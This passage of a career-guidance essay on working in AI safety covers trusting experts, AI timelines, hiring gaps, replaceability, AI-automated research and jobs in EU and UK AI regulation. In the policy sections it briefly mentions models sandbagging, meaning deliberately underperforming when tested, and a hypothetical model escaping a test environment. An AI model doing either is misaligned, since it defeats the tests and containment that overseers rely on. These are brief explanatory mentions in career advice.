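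Few newcomers can estimate these probabilities well. Many would rather find an organisation whose leaders seem sensible and work on whatever those leaders think important. The leaders may have studied the problem for years, and those at AI companies also see results from unreleased models. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda doubts that forming one's own view is a good way to reach true beliefs, because it isn't hard to find several smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer and average their opinions. Nanda is happy to rely on specialists for biosecurity.

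A newcomer who relies on other people's judgment still has to choose whom to trust. One who trusts Anthropic's leaders will probably conclude that a careful company at the front of the race makes the world safer, while one who trusts a group campaigning for a pause will conclude the opposite. Leaders also have money and reputations tied to their own strategy. When many people trust the same few leaders, they all make the same mistakes. Nanda treats the health of the community's thinking as a separate reason for people to form their own views, even if those views may be less accurate than an expert's.

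The job market gives people little reason to think hard about which danger to work on. Brinkman remarks that a hundred hours of such thinking probably doesn't improve a résumé. When MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers, tried teaching strategy, its fellows apparently said they would rather do the research they had come for.

How much independent judgement someone needs depends on the job. An accountant at a research charity can leave the choice of research to others, provided the charity's leaders can explain their theory of change and name something that would make them abandon it. A founder has to decide what to work on themselves. For jobs in between, it is safer to average the views of several experts who disagree, including at least one who thinks the organisation is a mistake, than to adopt its chief executive's view.

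### Fit and energy

Karnofsky advises people to first list several options that seem competitive with each other, and only then to choose the one where they will thrive. Personal fit and energy decide at that stage because, as he told 80,000 Hours, estimates of impact are too noisy beyond a certain point to help much. He is also wary of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate for a theoretical benefit.

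This is compatible with choosing carefully, as long as the care goes into making the list. Suppose one job's chain comes to 3% and another's to 4.5%, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. The estimates are too uncertain to show which job is better, so someone who would be twice as productive in the first should take it. If the first chain came to 0.03%, no plausible difference in productivity would make up for the gap.

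The conflict appears when people put a job on the list because they like the organisation. Karnofsky encourages them to look for employers whose style and mission appeal to them, and says that in much of today's work they will know whether it succeeded and get a fair performance review. But a review covers how well someone did the task, so the charity with the useless test could give its staff excellent reviews for years. People's energy for a subject can also change. Todd has seen many people become interested in one only after trying it, so a lack of excitement beforehand is a poor reason to drop a strong option.

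### How much time there is

A ten-year career plan is of little use if the decisive events happen within three years. Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours*, tries to give advice that works whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. In the May interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any job at a computer follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving fairly soon and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

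In February 2026, Todd was shocked to hear forecasters with some of the best track records give a 10% chance that automated research would arrive that year. Jack Clark put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. He works for Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, although Todd had heard similar views at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both forecasts date from early May 2026 or before, which is a long time ago in this field.

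Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. If that scenario doesn't happen, they can usually make a new plan. Todd counters that a student may not even have graduated by 2029, while someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd says the best year to aim for is the one that gives the largest product of a person's ability, which grows over time, the value of help, which falls, and the chance that the decisive events happen that year.

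The table shows this calculation for a student and a senior official, again with invented numbers. Each entry is the person's ability to help, multiplied by three in the fast scenario because help is scarcer there. For simplicity, the table omits the slowest scenario, but including it would favour more training.

| Choice | Fast scenario | Middle scenario | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
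| Student starts work now | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Student trains first | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Official starts work now | 50 × 3 = 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Official takes a degree first | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The student does better to train unless the fast scenario is more than 70% likely. At Clark's 60%, training is still the better choice for the student, but only by a ratio of 4 to 3. The official does better to start now if the fast scenario is at least about 6% likely, because a degree would add little to the contacts and authority the official already has. The two can therefore agree about the future of AI and still be right to make opposite choices.

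Timing also affects which theory of change makes sense. An official who expects the fast scenario would do better to enforce an existing incident-reporting law than to spend four years drafting a new one. The student can bet on the middle scenario and still change course if they choose training they can leave. Nanda, quoted by Wiblin, advises doctoral students to treat a PhD as a place to learn and to quit as soon as a better opportunity comes along.

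## Finding out where people are lacking

Work can have a strong theory of change and still not need another person. Hundreds of people may be applying to do it while an equally important job stays empty. Nobody keeps a register of these gaps, so people infer them from job advertisements, employers' complaints and the number of people in training. Most of the published evidence comes from organisations that train or place people, and these organisations benefit from reports of a shortage.

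### What employers advertise

Weronika Zurek, who studies hiring in the field, counted the skills needed in 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each posting has one or more tags for its main skills, so the shares of postings that need each skill add up to more than 100%.

| Skill | Postings | Share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
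| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Operations | 702 | 19% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Strategy | 298 | 12% (since June 2024) |
| Outreach | 253 | 7% |
| Data | 83 | 2% |
| Legal | 44 | 1% |
| Finance | 43 | 1% |
| Other | 176 | 5% |

The figure for operations is too high, because the board had no separate tag for strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction brings it down to about 15%. The "research" tag is also broader than it sounds. Of the 1,571 research postings, 414 were also tagged as policy, and these make up nearly half of all policy postings. Few postings had a legal tag, but most of those also had a policy tag, so a lawyer who searches only for legal jobs will probably miss some suitable ones.

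The mix of skills depends heavily on the employer.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Non-profits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

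These four groups cover fewer than half of the postings, since Zurek left many small organisations unclassified. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also distorts the figures for public institutions because it placed 215 of their 386 postings. Without it, the share that needed policy skills rises to 75% and the share that needed software engineering falls to 12%. A programmer who wants to work for a government will therefore find most of the openings at this institute.

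The AI companies' most surprising need is security. Zurek (2026) points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that nearly half of their postings needed it, yet very few programmes train people for it. The companies also account for 314 of the 683 security postings on the whole board, so someone who refuses to work for them rules out almost half of those jobs.

Zurek looked separately at 349 leadership posts, with titles such as director, head or founder. Just over half needed management skills, about a third needed operations skills, and about a third needed policy skills. Only 8.6% had a research tag and 2.9% a software engineering tag. This is good evidence that an experienced manager can lead an organisation in this field without having been a researcher. Technical knowledge may still be useful to a leader, because the tags record only the main skills, and an employer may take some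 understanding of AI for granted.

### What employers say they can't find

In 2025 Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, employers had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff (people who help a chief executive run the organisation), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. 80,000 Hours published no counts or response rate, so readers can't tell how many leaders mentioned each group, and the shortage of Mandarin speakers, for example, might amount to a handful of jobs.

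Several respondents thought that, except in technical research, someone with one to three years of experience in a relevant skill needed only a short course or a fellowship (a paid training placement of some months, usually with a mentor) to be hired.

Employers of technical researchers want more senior people. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of supervision drops, so teams with money to spare still reject promising applicants and hire those who can work alone. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but didn't have permission to add posts.

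The interviews also showed that AI companies have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers build them into products without making the products worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill the second kind of job largely from their own engineering staff, so outsiders may never see it advertised.

MATS chose which organisations to approach, one person did all the interviews, and the published findings are that person's synthesis of impressions. Few interviews covered governance. MATS also depends on donations to train researchers, which gives it a reason to say the field is short of researchers. But the main finding is somewhat inconvenient for MATS, because it implies that another hundred junior researchers would do little to relieve the shortage.

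BlueDot Impact heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main gap is people who can lead work independently and care about AI risk. It recommends BlueDot's own free course to those who lack knowledge of the field. BlueDot has an obvious conflict of interest here, though the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also mentioned its courses more than any other programme.

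These sources are less independent than they look. Zurek's *Talent Constraints* reviews everything Zurek could find from about three years, but it relies heavily on MATS and a few other prolific publishers. It also reports "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations need, so any confident ranking of policy shortages is suspect.

### How many people are in training

The usual estimate of supply is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will go through research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 through other fellowships. Both numbers come from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field publishes. Zurek's review repeats the first number rather than estimating it independently.

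By these figures, almost nine in ten fellows come from research programmes, but 57% of postings on the 80,000 Hours board had no research tag. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch, since an experienced programmer or security engineer doesn't usually need a fellowship to find work. The mismatch is more worrying for generalists, who have few other ways to prove that they understand the field.

The numbers in the LessWrong post are rough, as its footnotes show. The research figure is a projection based partly on data that ended in late 2024. The list of 20 programmes includes policy fellowships as well as technical ones. It also includes both SPAR and MATS, which the post describes as successive steps on the same career path, so someone who did both in one year would count twice.

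The 300 come from seven programmes for journalists, founders, political staff, communicators and university group organisers. None mainly trains people to run an office or manage a research team, and the post estimates that organisations hire only 5 to 10 field-building generalists a year from the existing programmes. The boundary between the groups is also blurred, because the LessWrong post counts some people from governance and policy fellowships as researchers. Zurek separately guesses that these fellowships alone turn out people in the "mid-hundreds" each year.

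The post's most striking evidence is that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified people, while other vacancies may get hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 from people who meet the basic requirements. This is based on the experience of organisations that the post doesn't name. The post also advertises a remedy, the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists run by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation. However, it claims only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more.

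The job numbers are just as discouraging for researchers. McAleese's 2025 count and growth rates imply about 280 new posts in the following year. Even if the field is three times as large as that count suggests, there would be more than two research fellows for every new post of any kind. Some fellows are students who don't want a job yet, some are counted twice, and people leaving their jobs create more openings. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is among the most prestigious programmes, and the others probably place a smaller share.

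Supply has changed since April. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so the number of willing mentors limits how far it can grow. MATS has now moved from two cohorts a year to three and added a track for founders and field-builders. By November the Generator Residency had produced two new programmes, one for senior security professionals and one for technical people moving into policy. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists both. The gap outside research is attracting attention, so someone who starts preparing for it now should expect more competition than the April figures suggest.

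### Why a posting is not the same as a need

In February 2026 a frustrated job-seeker asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why 80,000 Hours kept calling for more people when each vacancy seemed to attract hundreds of strong applicants. Barnes replied (*80,000 Hours says we need more people*, 2026) that many applicants had excellent credentials but lacked the particular skills or knowledge of the field that the job required. He added that an organisation may need more people but not have the managers to take them on.

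The job-seeker answered that technology companies had shown what real urgency looks like during the pandemic, when they hired fast and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, and that if managers are the bottleneck, charities should spend their money on managers and training. This seems largely right. Counting job postings also understates the need for research managers, because a good one allows an organization to create posts for several more researchers. Zurek's review describes research managers as particularly hard to find and notes that they needn't be great researchers themselves.

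Other needs never appear on job boards because employers fill many posts through private hiring rounds, which Zurek suspects is especially common for senior posts. Job boards also reveal little about shortages in small occupations. In Zurek's review, Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety, so even a severe shortage would produce few advertisements.

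Job advertisements can also overstate the need for people to work on AI risk. An employer may advertise the same vacancy twice, which makes one hard-to-fill post look like two. A company may need a security engineer mainly to protect its commercial secrets.

Zurek counted only postings that 80,000 Hours had selected as jobs that do good, and a board with different views would give different shares. How jobs are defined matters even more outside the field. LinkedIn's chief executive said that "AI safety" vacancies had risen 91% in twelve months (InternetUA, *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ*, 2026), but the article's examples include posts in child protection and rule compliance. These jobs are worthwhile, though most have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

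Old postings can mislead as well. Zurek's shares combine three years of postings, so they don't show any recent rise or fall. In the wider American market, cybersecurity postings fell 26.4% through September 2026 while AI roles grew (Curry, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects security analyst employment to grow 21% between 2025 and 2035. Anyone about to retrain in security should check this month's vacancies at the employers they have in mind.

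### Who would do the job otherwise

Suppose that Sophie, a charity worker, saves ten lives a week, and that the person who would otherwise have had her job would have saved nine. Her counterfactual effect is then one life a week. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) uses this example as part of an argument for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. If Sophie turned down the charity job, somebody else would do most of the same good, but if she turned down a job at a bank, whoever took it would probably not give the salary away. MacAskill guesses that, in general, half of a charity worker's benefit would happen anyway, compared with nine-tenths in Sophie's case.

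MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which often used this argument in its early years and later apologised for presenting it too simply. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd worried that the argument had put people off useful jobs. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody, or the first choice may be much better than the second. And if you take the job, the person who would have had it is free to do something useful elsewhere.

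The first possibility makes a very large difference. In the invented example below, a person has two job offers, and their work would be worth 100 units a year in either job.

| | Junior research post | Chief-of-staff post |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the person declines | Someone 95% as good starts at once | The post is empty for six months, then someone 90% as good starts |
| Counterfactual effect after one year | 5 | 55 |
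| After two years | 10 | 65 |
| After three years | 15 | 75 |

Without this person, the chief-of-staff post would produce nothing for the first six months and 45 (half of 90) in the rest of the first year, so the person adds 55, which is 11 times their effect in the research post. Over three years the ratio falls to 5, because the post is empty only in those first six months. The ratio would also be smaller if colleagues covered part of the work while the post was empty, though they would have to neglect something else.

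These results depend on how good the next candidate is, and employers' own estimates of second choices are lower. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people from organisations connected with effective altruism how much money would compensate them for losing a candidate.

| Average compensation for | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
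| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these averages, the first choice adds about a third of the post's value over the second choice, rather than 5% or 10%. With that figure in the example, the first-year effect is 33 in the research post and 67 in the empty chief-of-staff post, so the effect is twice as large in the empty post, rather than 11 times. Seniority also matters, since employers valued a senior first choice who had a ready replacement more than a junior hire for a post that would otherwise be empty.

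The survey figures are shaky. Individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, several respondents found the questions too hard, and not all the organisations worked on AI. A few very high answers also pull up the averages, whereas the median premium for a junior first choice was $50,000. Taken literally, the averages mean an employer would be about as happy with its favourite junior candidate working two-thirds of the time as with the runner-up working full-time. That is hard to believe when several hundred people have applied, since the best two are likely to be close and employers can't measure ability that precisely. The gap in value between them is probably well below a third.

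Comparing a candidate only with the runner-up also ignores what the runner-up does next. Each displaced person may displace somebody else, which Todd (2012) calls the iteration effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*. Suppose four researchers would produce 100, 95, 90 and 85 units a year, and there are three equally important posts. Without the best researcher, the total is 95 + 90 + 85 = 270. With the best researcher, it is 100 + 95 + 90 = 285. The best researcher therefore adds 15 units, the difference between their output and that of the person left without a post, rather than the 5 units separating them from the runner-up.

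Crowded fields look a little better if the people a new hire displaces stay in useful work, but less so if they give up after a year of rejections. The simplest way for a candidate to find out how replaceable they are, and the one 80,000 Hours recommends, is to ask the employer what it would do if they said no. If the employer names a strong alternative, the candidate has good reason to consider any other offer they have.

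### Whether AI will make judgement more valuable

AI may change this job market before a student finishes a degree. The people MATS interviewed expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected more demand for people who could direct AI systems, make strategic decisions and exercise research taste, which is the ability to pick promising questions and prioritize the right work. They expected this because they had already seen experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody then had to rewrite.

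Figures from cybersecurity fit this pattern. Senior-titled roles in the G7 countries grew by 65% in a year and junior ones by only 5.9%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). But employers also cut junior hiring for other reasons, and such large growth is hard to reconcile with the fall in American postings, which suggests that the two reports count different things. MATS made similar forecasts about the field's needs in 2024 and never formally checked them, though Teichman thinks they were roughly right.

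*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best test so far of whether research taste will stay scarce. It tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip.

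Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. Because there were only eight problems, the plausible range for that ratio is 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

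This is strong evidence that not all of research taste is safe from automation. But it covers only the part that comes after choosing a problem, and each problem came with a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, roughly halved, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

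None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new kind of component, and neither did any of the human submissions, so the comparison doesn't show that people are still better at inventing them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a separate test of how well models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. People therefore still seem to have an advantage at the earliest stage of research. That advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the test includes only proposals that researchers had judged confidently and rated far apart. Before the researchers discussed their scores, their estimated agreement was just 53%. The test also measures agreement with experts, who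 may share the same mistakes, whereas *TasteVal* measures whether the experiments worked.

The forecast from the MATS interviews is therefore half right. Judgement about which problems matter and which results to trust still looks valuable. But skill at designing the next experiment for a problem someone else has defined is already easy to find, and that skill was a large part of what made junior researchers worth hiring.

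### Planning years of training

Even if the slower of the two trends in *TasteVal* holds, the models' results would improve about threefold during a two-year master's degree and 17-fold during a five-year doctorate. Trends like this often change, so the exact figures are too uncertain to plan around. But the trend still makes it risky to spend five years learning mainly to run experiments on well-defined problems.

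In the earlier comparison of timelines, training first scored an average of 5 for the student, and starting work now scored 3. All of the value of training first came from a score of 10 in the middle scenario. If AI takes over more than 40% of what the student learns, that 10 falls below 6 and starting now is better. If AI also reduces the value of the early job in the middle scenario by the same proportion, the break-even point is about 57%. What the student studies can therefore matter as much as how long the training takes.

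A good training position would give the student practice at choosing problems, with a supervisor who explains why most of the choices were wrong. It would also teach them a skill that employers outside research want, such as managing a project or explaining a technical result to officials. If junior posts become scarcer, positions like this will be harder to find later, so there is a reason to take one early even if it is not the most prestigious.

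Someone halfway through another career is in a better position. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* suggested that a competent senior professional can learn enough about the field in weeks to do most generalist roles, whereas the judgement and outside contacts that senior roles require take years or decades to build. Other employers put much more weight on knowledge of the field, so weeks may be optimistic. Even so, a hospital manager with 15 years' experience who enrols in a machine-learning degree would spend two years learning a skill that thousands of people already gain through fellowships, without using the experience that employers say they can't find.

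## Jobs in government, law, policy and politics

Many people in ordinary public service already have skills that AI governance needs. Someone who has inspected food factories or prosecuted a cartel knows how to get information from a reluctant company. Someone who has worked for a legislator knows why most bills fail. These people usually know less about AI, but several of these jobs require little knowledge of it at the start.

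### What the work involves

| Work | What fills an ordinary week | How it could lower AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting rules | Comparing versions of a clause, consulting companies and other departments, briefing a minister | Companies must take a precaution they would otherwise skip |
| Enforcing rules | Asking a company for documents, checking its answers, proposing a remedy | Companies that ignore the rules have to change or pay |
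| Testing models for a government | Trying to make a new model help with a weapon or a hack | The company hears about a flaw before criminals find it |
| Advising legislators | Reading bills, meeting lobbyists, writing a two-page memo before a vote | A legislator notices that a clause would let the riskiest models through |
| Litigating | Collecting internal records, questioning witnesses, negotiating a settlement | A court order or settlement changes how a company tests its models |
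| Writing technical standards | Arguing over the wording of a test procedure | A vague duty becomes something an inspector can check |
| Negotiating between states | Looking for a text that several governments can sign | Countries can be careful without fearing that a rival will overtake them |
| Running for office or staffing a campaign | Calling donors, meeting voters, preparing for debates | More of the people who vote on AI laws understand the danger |

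Litigators can act without waiting for a new law. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 while legislators elsewhere were still debating. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, and if those become public, legislators and other states can use them.

Widely used software can set standards for AI testing, as committees do. The UK AI Security Institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). An engineer who improves Inspect may therefore change how models are tested in several countries before a committee has agreed on the first draft of a standard.

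Smaller countries employ negotiators too. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and the American government opposes international regulation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, European officials hoped that an agreement had become more likely, and they are pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A diplomat in Helsinki or Oslo could influence the result more than a junior one in Washington.

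### One regulator lacks staff and another lacks power

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. The rules impose extra duties for the most advanced models, covering loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological incidents, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million.

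The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

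Few people do this work. The safety team had 40 people before August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number at 36. At the end of July the EU said it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Two months later the New York Times still counted only about 40 in the safety unit, so the new people had either not arrived or gone to other units. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement, but even half that number would require a lot of hiring.

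Britain has the opposite problem. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department, DSIT. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). But the institute can't compel companies to share their models. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

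The two bodies therefore need different people. In Brussels, another investigator or tester eases an obvious shortage. In London, an official who drafts a law giving the institute a right of access, or an adviser who secures the votes to pass it, might contribute more than another tester would. That depends on whether any government wants such a law. If ministers have already decided against it, the official could spend years on a draft that nobody introduces.

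### What employers find missing

The few governance employers in the MATS interviews said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch and what a regulator is allowed to do. Reading can teach only some of this, because much of it concerns timing and relationships. For example, an adviser has to know that a committee's staff will ignore even a brilliant memo if it arrives the day after they have settled the text.

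Many people also struggle to write for non-experts. Most governance work is explaining technical matters in meetings, memos and briefs. Where a researcher might write that a model "exhibits elevated sandbagging propensity under evaluation", a minister needs to read that the model sometimes does worse on purpose when it is being tested, so a good score doesn't prove it is safe.

Employers also want people who can work with opponents and accept partial wins. Suppose an adviser wants outside auditors to examine every frontier model, but the committee chair will agree only to incident reports. A patient adviser would accept the reports instead of walking away, make sure they include the test records an auditor would need, and ask for auditors again after the first bad incident.

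Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists much the same skills. Based on unpublished data, it also reports shortages of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Its list draws on only five posts, so its agreement with MATS is weak confirmation. Job advertisements are a better check, and they suggest that knowledge of AI is sometimes optional. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sought operations specialists to track companies' replies, prepare briefings and notice missed deadlines. It treated an understanding of AI policy as an advantage, not a requirement, for both these specialists and paralegals.

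### Place, citizenship and clearance

Many government jobs depend on more than skill. American policy work usually requires living in Washington, or at least spending a lot of time there, and EU work usually means Brussels. Some jobs also require a particular degree, citizenship or a security clearance. People should check these conditions before spending a year preparing.

Britain's AI Security Institute can hire engineers and researchers of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. For other jobs, applicants need Commonwealth citizenship, permission to settle in Britain or some other qualifying status. A Canadian therefore meets the nationality rule for a policy analyst job, but an American usually doesn't. If a job needs vetting, the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain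 and the highest at least ten.

Britain's civil service regulator has also let the AI Security Institute hire some specialists quickly, without the usual open competition, because people in their part of the job market may start work a week after applying (Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026)). That helps engineers more than policy staff. In October 2026 the institute listed eight openings, nearly all technical, and at least four were only invitations to express interest. The extra £120 million came later that month, so the list may grow.

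### A competition lawyer applies to Brussels

Marieke, an invented example, is a Dutch lawyer with a master's degree. She spent five years advising companies accused of fixing prices and four more investigating such companies for a national regulator. She wants to work on loss of control and has never trained a model.

*Make a Difference* (2026), a European Commission advertisement for a legal officer in the AI Office, required EU citizenship, a high level of one EU language and a good level of a second. A lawyer with a master's degree needed at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on work on compliance or investigations. Experience in an unrelated area such as criminal defence would not have counted, however long.

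Most of Marieke's experience is useful on her first case. Suppose a company's model has escaped from a test environment. She asks the company for a list of every such escape in the past year, with the date, who noticed it and what they did next. A junior official might instead ask the company to describe its approach to safety, and would receive promotional material. Marieke knows that the company will call half of her list confidential, and she knows how to argue about that. She also knows that it will look for procedural mistakes if the case reaches a court, so she keeps a careful file from the start.

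But she can't tell whether the company's records would show an escape. She relies on the technology specialists in her team for that, and she has to learn enough to question them, including roughly how companies train, test and release a model and how much a test can prove. She also has to learn the AI Act, since the advertisement required knowledge of the legal problems the Act raises.

One of those problems is important enough to study before she applies. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act on the Hugging Face break-in, as Uuk notes, citing the New York Times. Marieke could write four pages on how far the exemption reaches, then ask an EU lawyer and an AI engineer to find the mistakes. This would take perhaps three or four weekends, show her whether she likes the subject, and give her something to discuss at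 an interview.

The job is less secure than Marieke's present one. The first contract lasts a year, including nine months of probation, and renewals can't take the total past six years, so she should ask her current employer for leave before she resigns. That advertisement closed in August 2026, and the larger call closed in September. The Commission expects about 40 contract posts in AI Act enforcement during 2027, if the budget allows, and will fill them mainly from people who answered the September call. She can register in the EU's recruitment database now and watch for the next call.

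Hiring her rather than the runner-up might make little difference, because Brussels has many competition lawyers. The difference will be larger if she becomes one of the few who can also follow an argument about test results. An American couldn't apply, but much of the same experience would be useful to a state attorney general suing an AI company.

### Fellowships and other ways in

Policy fellowships differ mainly in how close they bring people to real decisions. GovAI, a research organisation, runs fellowships of about three months in which each fellow completes a research project guided by an expert. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) and *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) both describe fellows from various professions and academic subjects, some of whom worked on topics entirely new to them. These fellowships suit people who need to learn the subject and show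 that they can write about it.

The Federation of American Scientists runs a fellowship for people who want to turn an idea into a detailed policy proposal. The 2026 fellows are working on subjects such as how to evaluate advanced models for government use and how to strengthen biosecurity. The 2026 round attracted 3,700 applicants, according to the federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

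Horizon places people in US government offices and think tanks, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. In the MATS interviews, employers thought that joining a real policy process was far more valuable than finishing a separate project alone. A researcher who has never worked in government would therefore probably gain more from a placement in a legislator's office than from writing another paper. Marieke already has the institutional experience, so a short research fellowship would fill her gap better.

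The number of applicants shouldn't put off people with relevant experience. Zurek found roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships connected with the field, and at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. Zurek suggests that too few applicants may have met the basic requirements.

It is harder to know what fellows do afterwards. Zurek cites Chris Clay's summary of several technical and governance programmes, which suggests that around 80% of alumni stay in the field, but both Clay and Zurek doubt the figure is reliable. It also can't show how many would have found jobs in the field without a fellowship.

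Others enter directly from a related job. Early members of the AI Office's safety unit came from the University of Oxford, the research institute RAND, Google and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The unit still had no head when the article was published in 2025.

### Whether anyone finds out that they helped

The main doubt about policy work is that its results are slow and hard to see. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until two years later. Someone who drafted those rules still doesn't know whether they will prevent any harm. Even if no catastrophe happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without the Act.

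Even direct work with the companies can fail to prevent harm. In May 2026 the British MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the AI Security Institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Poor feedback can discourage people and makes failures more likely to go unnoticed.

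Some of these jobs give feedback within weeks, though a treaty negotiator may wait ten years for it. A British minister said in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A tester who reports one can try the same attack on the next version. An enforcement lawyer who sends a company a question learns by the deadline whether it has answered.

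This quick feedback covers only the first steps of a theory of change. If a tester reports 20 flaws and the company repairs 16, but its own staff had already found 14 of those, the tester contributed two repairs, not 16. Nobody is likely to find out whether either of the two prevented a serious attack.

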